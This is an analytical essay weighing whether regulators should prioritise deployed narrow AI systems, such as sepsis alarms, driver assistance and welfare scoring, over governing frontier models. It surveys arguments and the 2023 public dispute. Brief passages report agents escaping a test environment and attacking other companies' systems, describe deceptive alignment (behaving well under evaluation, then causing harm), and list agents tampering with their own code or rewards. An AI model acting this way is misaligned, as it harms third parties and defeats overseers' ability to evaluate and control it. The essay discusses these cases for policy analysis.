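# Whether safety work on deployed narrow AI systems should come before governing more capable AI

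## The question and its terms

Governments that want to make artificial intelligence (AI) safe have to decide where to begin. A regulator with sixty staff and no money to hire more, for example, has to divide their time between two jobs. One is studying the AI systems already in use in the country, such as driver assistance in cars, hospital software that flags patients who may be developing sepsis, and scoring programs that a welfare office uses to choose which claims to investigate. The other is writing rules for the strongest AI models, which hold conversations and write software, and which their developers keep replacing with stronger ones.

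On the deployed-first view, safety work on systems in use should come before governing more capable AI, or at least take priority over it. Opponents reply that this is too slow, that lessons from simple systems are misleading about powerful ones, or that a government can do both jobs at once. Hardly anyone on either side thinks work on deployed systems is worthless. The two sides disagree about the order, so evidence that such work prevents crashes or wrongful accusations of fraud does not settle which job the sixty should take up first.

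### Definitions

A narrow AI system is built for one task or a small family of tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, gives ranking web search results and playing chess as examples. Systems that predict sepsis or steer a car are also narrow. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and companies adapt it to uses that its developer did not choose in advance. More capable AI means today's strongest general-purpose models and the stronger ones that people expect to follow. A deployed system is any system, narrow or general, in use outside testing.

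The distinction between narrow and general AI is not sharp. Bengio and colleagues class AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to a variety of tasks, though a layperson would probably call it specialized. Developers can also turn a general-purpose model into a product that does one job, for example by training it further on radiological images or by building a customer-service chatbot on another company's model. An inspector who treats such a product as a narrow system may miss part of what it can do.

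The terms for describing harm come from engineering. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a sepsis alarm running on a ward whose patients differ from those in its training data. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Risk characterisation means stating both, along with who could be harmed, under what conditions, and how uncertain the estimates are. Saying that the alarm may miss patients only identifies a hazard. Characterising the risk requires finding out how many septic patients in a thousand the alarm misses on wards of this kind, what happens to those it misses, whether the misses fall more heavily on some groups, and how far off these figures could be. The answer applies to an operating domain, which is the stated set of conditions in which the system is meant to work and for which its developer argues that it is safe.

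Governance covers the rules, institutions and practices by which a society steers how people build, release and use AI. Process rules govern how developers work, such as by requiring them to document their work, test their systems or report incidents, while substantive rules govern what they may build, release or use. Substantive rules usually require more knowledge. A legislature can require incident reports before anyone knows what the incidents will be, but a ban on releasing models above some level of risk is of little use until somebody can measure that risk.

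### The prerequisite claim and the priority claim

Some people who defend the deployed-first view make the prerequisite claim, that nobody can govern more capable AI well until people understand the risks of deployed narrow systems. Others make the weaker priority claim, that deployed systems deserve attention and money first, even if a government could govern more capable AI without first understanding those risks.

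The prerequisite claim is a claim of impossibility, so one good counterexample is enough to refute it. It would be false if a country required the developers of the strongest models to report serious incidents, the reports led to repairs that prevented harm, and nobody who drafted or enforced the rule relied on any study of narrow systems. A defender might still deny that this counted as good governance, or show that the drafters had borrowed more than they realised from older work on cars and hospitals. A fair test therefore needs a standard of good governance that both sides accept before they look at the case.

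The same case does not refute the priority claim, which is that the sixty staff would do more good working on deployed systems than on rules for stronger models. Even if a rule works, the hours spent on it might have prevented more harm in hospitals. Refuting the priority claim would require showing that an extra year of staff time prevents more harm when spent on stronger models, or that rules for those models would lose most of their value if they came late, whereas the hospital work could wait. Such evidence is hard to get because some of the harms on one side of the comparison have not happened. People who agree on every estimate can also disagree about how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against a steady run of smaller injuries.

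Someone who cares only about catastrophe from future AI has little reason to accept the priority claim, which would put systems such as welfare scoring first for their own sake. If the prerequisite claim were true, that person would still have to start with narrow systems, because governing stronger ones would depend on that work.

Timing matters to both claims. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early on a fast-moving technology may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The deployed-first view is partly a proposal for what to do while waiting for that data.

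### Why "narrow" and "deployed" no longer coincide

In the 2010s, "narrow" and "deployed" described nearly the same AI systems. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) contrasted artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that equals or exceeds human intelligence across many kinds of mental work, with the AI of the time, which solved "only narrow sets of tasks".

OpenAI's launch of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 ended that. In July 2026 CTV News reported that OpenAI's models had passed one billion active users and two million businesses, and a month later OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that more than a billion people used ChatGPT each week. Bengio and colleagues find that harmful uses of general-purpose systems are well documented, including fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent, although systematic figures on how often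 they occur are scarce. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes risks from the strongest systems as moving from potential concerns to real-world effects as industry and public services adopt those systems.

The deployed-first view now has two readings. On the narrow reading, safety work should start with systems such as driver assistance, sepsis alarms and welfare scoring. On the broad reading, it should start with whatever is in use, including chatbots, before turning to models that do not yet exist. The sixty staff could satisfy the broad reading by working only on ChatGPT and never examining a welfare scoring system. They would then be studying the same models that the rival plan wants to regulate, and the plans would differ only in whether to start with this year's model or next year's.

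The narrow and broad readings require different evidence. The narrow reading, at least when combined with the prerequisite claim, depends on transfer, the extent to which a finding, method or remedy from one kind of AI system holds for another. If little transfers from a sepsis alarm to a model that writes software, the alarm may still deserve attention for patients' sake, but work on it cannot be a prerequisite for governing the model. The broad reading depends on a smaller step, from one general-purpose model to its successor, but it lacks much of what made the deployed-first view distinctive. A study of harm from chatbots supports the broad reading but not the narrow one.

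Official surveys have had trouble separating the two kinds of system. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), a forerunner of the 2026 survey, excluded the risks of narrow AI from its scope. However, it used evidence about narrow systems throughout and acknowledged that they can pose significant risks in medicine, advertising and banking. The 2026 edition focuses more tightly on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability, and no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which were in the 2025 edition.

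### The split between near-term and long-term concerns

The dispute over which work should come first is older than ChatGPT. During the 2010s, researchers on the social effects of AI sorted themselves, or were sorted by others, into a near-term and a long-term camp. The near-term camp worked on privacy, biased algorithms, accidents with self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. The long-term camp worked on AGI and on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Relations between the camps were strained. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, cite the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars, and the scholar Kate Crawford, who called such worries "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Some in the long-term camp held that their problems were far more important than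 everyone else's. A few writers tried to reconcile the camps, including Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), who called the divide a mistake in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*.

Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the labels themselves were doing damage, because they run together four separate matters:

- Capabilities: whether to study the AI of today or much more advanced AI.
- Impacts: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further off.
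- Certainty: whether to work on well-understood problems or on speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to consider harms of every size or to favour the very large.

Each of these distinctions is a matter of degree, and a person's position on one does not determine their position on the others. For example, present-day algorithms might deepen inequality for generations, a concern that involves both current capabilities and distant impacts. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers were neglecting such questions because neither camp saw them as its responsibility.

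Prunkl and Whittlestone also give an example of two people arguing past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. But two of Bostrom's defenders pointed out that his argument did not depend on it coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone judge that Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and how tractable work on the problem was at the time. One example does not show how common such misunderstandings were, and their paper analyses concepts rather than counting cases. The analysis is still useful here because "deployed" is a term about capabilities, specifically which systems exist and are in use, while people who favour starting with deployed systems often do so for the sake of certainty, since the harms can be measured. In the 2010s both criteria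 picked out narrow systems, but general-purpose models now have a record of harm too, so an appeal to certainty no longer picks out narrow systems alone.

### The quarrel of 2023

The dispute reached the general public in the spring of 2023. In late March the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and overlooked the harms of systems already in use. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." In May, after the AI pioneer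 Geoffrey Hinton spoke publicly about the dangers, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) urged people to attend to today's problems.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, as did more than 350 researchers, executives and others, by Goudarzi's (2023) count. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also called it crucial to address the harms that people were already suffering. The signatories had not asked anyone to drop work on deployed systems, though critics expected the statement to have that effect.

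Most of the critics made the priority claim. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, argued that present harms should rank higher because public attention is limited, but that some research on extinction should go on. An editorial in *Nature* objected to doomsday talk largely for its effects on the debate, such as feeding competition between nations. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, came closest to the stronger, prerequisite claim. They made the priority claim when they wrote of the harms already under way, "They should be our priority". In the next sentence they asked why anyone should trust us to handle the risks of future AI if we will not do the hard work on present ones. That question leans towards the prerequisite claim, but it is about confidence and character, and it falls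 well short of arguing that good rules for stronger models are impossible without the earlier work.

Replies appeared over the summer. In *Nature and the machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) criticized the journal for not considering the consequences of being wrong, given its influence. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued that people could take such risks seriously and also talk about present harms.

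After the quarrel ended, the Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) made the priority claim again, arguing that the more urgent harms should be addressed first and the existential ones later. One reason it gave was that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician. Progress since then has made that premise outdated, so a priority claim that relies on more capable AI being far off needs a new argument.

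### The widening of "safety"

Part of the trouble is the word "safety". Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that its meaning has spread. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to broaden over time. "Bullying" once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. It now also covers milder acts (vertical creep) and new kinds of act, such as shunning a colleague at work (horizontal creep).

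The starting point is safety science, the engineering discipline behind standards for cars and industrial machinery. In this field, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, and the harms considered are mostly direct and physical. Its characteristic document is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given operating domain. The British nuclear industry introduced safety cases more than six decades ago.

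Fearnley and Habli find that "safety" in AI has broadened from their starting definition to include less severe harms, such as those to mental and emotional wellbeing, and two other kinds of harm. One is systemic injustice, such as biased decisions on hiring and loans. The other is existential risk, including loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. They don't judge whether the change is for the better or worse. It may push developers to spell out in a safety case which harms they have considered and for whom. But it has also divided researchers, and critics complain that a word covering every undesirable effect of software no longer guides anybody's work. The evidence, a collection of papers, official documents and public remarks, shows that the wider uses exist but not how far they have displaced the older one. Fearnley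 and Habli also acknowledge that safety science has definitions other than the one they start from.

If they are right, both sides of the 2023 quarrel had moved away from the engineers' meaning, in different directions. That meaning also fits only two of the regulator's three examples well. A car that fails to brake and an alarm that misses a septic patient are safety problems by the oldest standard in the field, but a welfare program that wrongly accuses claimants of fraud is one mainly in the wider sense. To deal with that program, the sixty staff would need lawyers and statisticians as much as safety engineers.

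## The case for starting with systems already in use

Writers who want governments to start with AI systems already in use make five arguments. They say that only existing systems provide data about failure, that regulators learn to inspect and enforce by doing it, and that more capable systems share methods and kinds of failure with current ones. They also say that people who disagree about extinction can agree about failures they can see, and that AI is harming people now. A reader can accept any one of these arguments and reject the others. Most of them support only the claim that work on deployed systems should come first.

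### Who makes the case

In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2025) draws on the history of safety engineering to argue that AI should be treated as the latest in a series of technologies, not as an exception. Aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity each developed their own safety science, but all of them build in redundancy, monitor continuously and revise their rules as evidence accumulates. On this view, making an exception of AI would mean relearning hard lessons from those fields.

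Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She wants developers to meet existing safety standards. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", which means keeping engineers' terms while changing their meaning. For example, a safety case should show that a system meets a risk limit set in advance, but Google DeepMind's safety framework uses the case to arrive at a target. The existing standards' limits are also numerical. At the lowest of four "safety integrity levels", a protective function may fail 1 to 10 per cent of the times it is needed, and at the highest, no more than 0.01 per cent.

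AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, bases its case on rights and democratic accountability. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), objects to letting AGI dominate the debate.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI's large effects to take decades, though critics dispute this forecast. They want policy to aim to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, which is a society's ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

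These writers disagree about long-term risks. Kasirzadeh accepts existential risk as a legitimate research topic but objects to treating extinction by superintelligence as the only or most urgent reason for policy. Loi and colleagues also take long-term risks seriously, but deny that AGI is inevitable. Narayanan and Kapoor do not rule out a catastrophe from AI that acts against its developers' intentions, though they call it the most speculative of the risks they discuss. Khlaaf is the most dismissive. According to a summary by the AI Now Institute, she described threats of human extinction as "fear-mongering" in *Nature* in September 2026 and said that unreliable AI in life-or-death settings worried her far more.

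None of these writers would leave the most capable models ungoverned in the meantime. Loi and colleagues write that highly capable models "already demand urgent governance", and Khlaaf and Myers West want general-purpose models in military use to pass the same tests as any other safety-critical system. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licences for building models but favour transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems. None of them states outright that safety work on deployed narrow systems is a prerequisite for governing more capable AI; at most, their premises might support that conclusion.

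### Knowledge

The argument from knowledge has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A sound estimate of a risk rests either on a record of similar events or on a precise model of how the harm comes about.
2. For catastrophes caused by future AI, nobody has either.
3. Systems in use do produce records of failure.
4. Anyone who wants sound estimates should therefore start with systems in use.

Narayanan and Kapoor supply the first two premises. They argue that a car insurer can set prices from past accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have only personal judgement, and their figures often differ by orders of magnitude. Loi and colleagues add that polling experts about unprecedented events does not produce a frequency like the one obtained by tossing a coin many times. Richards and colleagues think that the unknowns grow so fast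 as forecasts look further ahead that planning around distant ones is impractical.

Judgements about the risk of human extinction from AI differed widely in September 2026. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. President Trump had no concerns about extinction, according to *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026).

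Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, writes risk as R = H × E × V, where H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value exposed to it and V is how vulnerable that value is. Suppose a hospital treats 200 septic patients a year, its alarm misses 30 per cent of them, and one in ten of those missed dies as a result. The expected loss is 0.3 × 200 × 0.1, or six deaths a year, and the hospital can check every term by counting. For extinction, Benthall finds the exposure clear enough, since it is all human life after some date in the next decade, but the hazard is just "AI", which is too vague to be assigned a probability.

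Faults have to be counted where people use the system, because tests before release can miss serious ones. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a sepsis alarm sold by the American company Epic. It looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This predicted sepsis well in the historical data, but on a ward the information arrives too late to be useful.

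The argument from knowledge might make work on deployed systems a prerequisite for substantive rules such as bans, which depend on calibrated estimates, but not for process rules. The argument also has an internal difficulty. If nothing in the past resembles a catastrophe caused by advanced AI closely enough to serve as a record, then missed sepsis cases do not either. Data from narrow systems can calibrate estimates for stronger ones only if the two fail in similar ways, which the argument does not establish. By itself, it supports the priority claim, on the ground that money does more good where someone can measure the result.

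One reply is to build the missing model. AI companies publish thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise extra safeguards, but these differ between companies. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, derive common ones. For cyber and biological attacks, they start from expected harm and model the ways it could arise and the conditions under which a developer releases an AI system. For AI that automates AI research, they use the observed rate of AI progress. They acknowledge gaps in the evidence, so their thresholds may be wrong. But because their assumptions are explicit, critics can test them one at a time, which answers part of Benthall's complaint.

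The third premise also no longer applies only to narrow systems. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists a series of failures in general-purpose systems between July and September 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Google announced that its Gemini models had broken into three companies' systems. Because such failures are now documented, the argument from knowledge supports the broad reading of the deployed-first view at least as much as the narrow one.

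Narayanan and Kapoor reach a different policy conclusion from the same uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was either zero or one, and further measurement showed which. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of catastrophic misalignment may also really be zero and that research can clarify it, unlike the risk of nuclear war, where more observation would not remove much of the uncertainty. So they would fund research into how attackers actually use AI, have governments monitor failures, and judge any AI policy partly by the evidence it generates. These proposals support investigating advanced AI alongside deployed systems, but they do not establish which should come first.

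### Institutions

The institutional argument is that a government should start with today's AI systems because governing stronger AI will require competent inspectors, investigators and enforcement lawyers. They become competent by practising, and today's systems are the ones available to practise on. If the regulator with sixty staff spent a year investigating sepsis alarms, it would train its staff as well as help patients.

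Kasirzadeh points to aviation, where early aircraft inspections grew over decades of learning from failures into today's strict airworthiness directives. AI regulators could copy its system of certification, along with the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale. The essay proposes four measures:

- require baseline safeguards, such as testing against deliberate attack, for any AI that affects safety or rights;
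- set up a confidential database of near misses like the one in aviation;
- fund "safety science courts", independent bodies that would audit models and try to replicate developers' claims;
- pay for open-source oversight tools that small developers and regulators could afford.

Kasirzadeh also expects measurable standards to leave companies less room for "compliance theatre", such as speculative pledges about preventing doomsday.

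Others emphasise who inspects AI systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), a British research body, concludes from experience in other sectors that voluntary schemes cannot replace regulators with real enforcement powers. It wants those regulators and independent bodies to lead the development of the tests. Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, finds that government and outside inspectors repeatedly visit other high-risk industries, while AI developers mostly govern themselves. In a September 2026 opinion piece for *Nature*, Khlaaf made the same comparison with aviation and banking and, according to the AI Now Institute's summary, called for independent oversight and meaningful penalties.

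Regulators' experience does seem to matter. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, companies that use AI in aviation still have to meet existing safety standards, mainly because regulators can penalise those that fail. Regulators were slow to act on social media, where recommendation algorithms choose what people see. But the two cases differ in other ways, as the essay acknowledges. Investigators can usually trace a crash to a faulty product, whereas researchers still argue about what harm a social media feed has done, and transport has had more than a century to develop its standards. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference is due to regulators' experience.

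Of the five arguments, this one offers the most believable version of the prerequisite claim, because a country can't enforce rules on powerful models without a competent regulator. However, work on narrow systems is only one way of getting one. A critic would reply that the sixty staff could practise on the strongest models. Checking a sepsis alarm teaches an inspector to compare alerts with patient records, which is little help in reading the logs of an AI agent that has broken out of a test environment. The skills that do carry over, such as compelling a company to hand over documents or imposing a fine that survives an appeal, already exist in the agencies that oversee aircraft and medicines, and a new AI regulator could hire from them. The historical examples show why AI needs outside inspection, but not which AI systems the inspectors should visit first. The argument still supports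 the priority claim, most strongly in a country whose regulator can get into a hospital but has no access to a leading AI laboratory.

### Continuity

If stronger AI systems use many of the same methods as present ones and fail in many of the same ways, then a remedy for a failure in today's systems should also help with that failure in stronger ones. The engineer Missy Cummings reasons this way from self-driving cars to chatbots.

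Two of the systems Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, one narrow and one general-purpose, failed after tests that differed from real use in ways their developers had not noticed. Epic's alarm failed because its test data contained information that a ward would not have. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. Khlaaf expects weaknesses to carry over in companies as well as in software. In remarks published by the AI Now Institute, she called it "highly doubtful" that firms unable to guard their systems in benign cases could do so in complex military and surveillance operations.

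The largest body of evidence for continuity comes from *AI Safety for Everyone*, a literature review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025). They searched the academic indexes Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined a term for AI, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for some stage in a system's life, from design to removal. The search returned 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. They screened titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full, and kept 383. To qualify, a paper had to focus on AI, give the need for safe AI as a motive, and offer something useful beyond one field of application.

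They sorted the papers by the kind of risk each addressed. From most to least common, the eight kinds were:

- noise and outliers: errors or unusual cases in the data;
- lack of monitoring, which includes models whose workings nobody can inspect;
- system misspecification: developers misunderstand what the system is for or what it needs;
- lack of control enforcement, which includes agents whose goals differ from what people want;
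- unsafe exploration: a system does damage while learning by trial and error;
- adversarial attack: someone crafts inputs or training data to make the system fail;
- non-stationary distributions: the world changes after training;
- undesirable behaviour, which includes agents that alter their own code or tamper with their rewards.

The few papers on existential risk fell into the last and smallest group. The most common work was developing algorithms and testing them on data, followed by simulating learning agents. About a tenth of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, often untested. In the later essay, Kasirzadeh says roughly two thirds of the papers propose or test a concrete remedy. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety research extends ordinary safety engineering, and that the line between near-term and long-term problems is less sharp than people think. For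 example, resistance to attack matters both for a system that reads road signs and for a far more powerful one.

The review has limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. The search ended on 1 November 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT, so it cannot show what researchers have studied since general-purpose models came into wide use. It excluded most preprints and all the online forums where much of the discussion of advanced AI takes place. The small number of papers on extinction therefore does not measure how much effort goes into that problem or how seriously researchers take it. The search terms also affected the ranking, since a search for "robust" will return many papers on noisy data.

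The deployed-first view faces a further problem, which is that the review is evidence about current techniques more than about systems in use. It excluded papers tied to one field of application, which probably removed many studies of particular hospital alarms and particular cars. Most of the papers it kept concern present-day methods in the laboratory, and it notes that real-world testing of physical systems such as robots is rare. A count of topics also cannot show whether a fix for one kind of system works on another, even though aviation engineers and AI researchers both worry about reliability.

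The argument from knowledge is missing a premise that the narrow reading of the prerequisite claim needs, which is continuity between narrow and more capable systems. Even perfect continuity would not make narrow systems the necessary starting point, because lessons would transfer in both directions. If a sepsis alarm and a chatbot share a fault, the regulator can study the fault in the chatbot and apply the lesson to the alarm. Continuity would still make work on narrow systems more valuable, so the argument adds weight to the priority claim.

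Critics answer that some failures require abilities that narrow systems lack. The standard example is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during evaluation and does harm once it has enough power. A sepsis alarm cannot do that. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they consider it an engineering problem that developers can address by examining a model's internals, using other AI to detect deception, and keeping safeguards outside the model. Kasirzadeh grants that AI presents "fundamentally different challenges" but relies on the record of gradual improvement in other industries. Both replies depend on early failures being visible and small enough to learn from. Aviation met both conditions, since a crash is hard to miss and leaves other people able to investigate it.

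### Legitimacy

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think the disagreement over AI catastrophe is unlikely to go away, because the two camps differ in their whole outlook and not just over a few facts. Kasirzadeh argues that societies may never agree on a probability of extinction, but they can agree that financial models should resist manipulation and that autonomous vehicles should obey speed limits. On these premises, a government should begin with rules against failures that everyone can observe.

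Narayanan and Kapoor offer California's 2024 AI safety bill as evidence. Its opponents included companies protecting their interests, but also scholars and advocates of progress. Drawing on their own experience in the debate rather than a survey, Narayanan and Kapoor report that many in this second group thought the state was exceeding its authority, because the bill's justifications made sense only to people who already shared its premises. Kasirzadeh also expects practical gains. Lawmakers could act on specific failures without taking a position on superintelligence, and security experts, ethicists and safety engineers would find it easier to join a coalition that recognised their work. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that talk of extinction usefully focuses attention and funding by arguing that it becomes counterproductive when it crowds out other research or damages public trust.

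Khlaaf and Myers West connect legitimacy with who decides how safe is safe enough. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the analysis of technological risk. Starr saw that the answer depends on values as well as numbers. For example, some people might think it worse to disable one person for a year than 365 people for a day each, while others might care most about the chance of a single event that kills many. Starr thought that in a democracy, technologists should only supply the figures, and representatives and regulators should decide what risks to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the ordinary risks of living. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now make such decisions themselves and justify this by citing an arms race and existential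 risk.

This supports the priority claim as advice about which laws to pass first. It would support the prerequisite claim only if the public rejected any rule on stronger models until it had seen rules on ordinary ones succeed. Kasirzadeh says only that tangible short-term benefits "can legitimize and sustain" long-term work on existential risk.

But the principle doesn't necessarily favor rules on narrow systems, because it sorts rules by whether people with different beliefs could accept them. Some rules on the strongest models pass that test. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list adverse event reporting, whistleblower protection and early warning systems among the measures that would help however AI develops. Rules on narrow systems can fail the same test. Everyone may agree that a car should stop at a red light, but voters disagree sharply about how hard a welfare office should look for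 fraud and how many false accusations are tolerable.

Observable failures are also no longer limited to simple systems. After the incidents of summer 2026, Futrelle (2026) argued in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, that recent reports of AI's destructive power justified fear and aggressive regulation. Constantin reports that staff at AI laboratories, American lawmakers and the European Union were calling for limits in the same month. They could do so without agreeing on a probability of extinction.

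### Justice

The last argument is moral. AI systems are injuring identifiable people and violating their rights. Governments have a duty to protect those people, and a speculative benefit to others, however large, does not remove that duty. Since money and attention are limited, present victims should come first.

Loi and colleagues give the most developed version of this argument. They object to judging actions by multiplying the probability of an outcome by its value. On that calculation, even a 1 per cent chance of affecting nearly endless future generations outweighs anything that can happen to people alive today, so respect for their rights no longer affects the result. They reply that dignity and justice are not quantities that a larger number can outweigh. They say they can reject the calculation and still care about people in the future.

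They also argue that the arithmetic has guided where resources go, and cite the $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to research on AI safety and alignment. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a related complaint about attention. In a speech reported in Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*, a listener objected that present risks such as chatbot addiction were already well known, and Tufekci answered, "I keep seeing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction." Sarah Myers West sees a commercial interest in OpenAI's requests for regulation. In remarks published in the AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI*, West says that when the company asks for regulation of AGI, or of models above some threshold, it leaves out everything it already sells.

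Writers were still making the same argument in the autumn of 2026. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) contends that the damage from AI is already visible, and blames inflated claims about AI for its use in war and health care before it is ready. Hayes (2026), in *What Actually Matters About AI Right Now*, relays a CNN report of an American intelligence analyst who accepted an AI tool's false conclusion that a Chinese ship was carrying materials linked to a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI to write a credible-looking report of this, and American planes had taken off before the military action was averted. Hayes points out that no machine had wanted anything. The case also undermines the assumption that only future harms are large, since an ordinary error by a tool already in use could have started a war.

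Justice is the strongest argument for the priority claim, but it gives almost no support to the prerequisite claim because it puts welfare claimants first for their own sake. Loi and colleagues do suggest one connection, in which violations of rights may erode democracy, a weakened democracy may fail to coordinate, and a society that cannot coordinate may be unable to deal with existential threats. They consider this path to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI. They offer no data on how often one step leads to the next, and they concede that their criticism of how longtermists treat such paths needs empirical research.

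The strongest objection does not depend on future generations. Extinction within a decade would kill people alive now, including welfare claimants and hospital patients. With a world population of about eight billion, a 1 per cent chance of extinction is an expected loss of 80 million lives, and a claimant has as strong a right to protection from it as from a false accusation of fraud. Loi and colleagues can answer that the 1 per cent estimate has no sound basis, but that answer relies on the argument about knowledge. Someone who accepts the estimate can fully share their concern for present people and still want the sixty staff to begin with the most capable models.

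## How the risks of a deployed system are identified and measured

If the sixty staff started with systems in use, they would have an established routine to follow. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) says that safety engineering began around 1950 as a response to the risks of space flight and some military equipment. An engineer sets out what the system is and where it will work, looks for hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and argues in a safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable. Once the system is in use, somebody monitors it, collects incident reports, corrects the faults and repeats the steps. A mistake at an early step carries through to the later ones, because nobody will estimate the probability of a hazard that was never listed, or watch for it on the ward.

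### The system and its operating domain

The analyst first describes the system, the people who use it and the place where they use it, then uses this description to decide what to study and to record the operating domain. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers have to limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

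The narrowest risk analysis of a sepsis alarm would cover only the software, which computes a score from vital signs and laboratory results. A more useful one would also cover the laboratory that supplies the blood counts, the nurse who reads the score and the doctor who decides on antibiotics. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), an analysis of a clinical machine-learning system, covered data collection, model development and clinical use. The lead analyst worked from published articles and conversations with two experts who had helped to build the system. Its clinical use was not fully developed, so the analysis had to rely on a simulation and had the least evidence about the stage closest to patients.

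This step can also fail later, when a system leaves its operating domain without anyone noticing. This can happen when a hospital opens a cancer ward or a neighbouring hospital buys the same software. Developers sometimes try to avoid the problem by analysing a component for every possible use at once. McDermid and colleagues found this harder than analysing an actual design. One of them advised on an electric motor for cars that might drive one wheel or a whole axle, and the analysis had to cover each arrangement. Covering every use is far harder for a general-purpose model, because its users choose the task.

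### Finding hazards

The analyst then uses the description to list hazards, their possible causes and the requirements that would prevent them. Engineers have several methods for this. Fault tree analysis starts from a known hazard and works down to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from the failure of a single part and works up to its effects on the system. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team considers how the system might deviate from each thing it should do.

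The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) argues that these methods miss accidents in which every part works as specified. Its example is the Mars Polar Lander, which used engines to slow its descent and software to shut them off on landing. Sensors on the legs were supposed to detect the ground, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This behaviour was expected, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements, so the software registered a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

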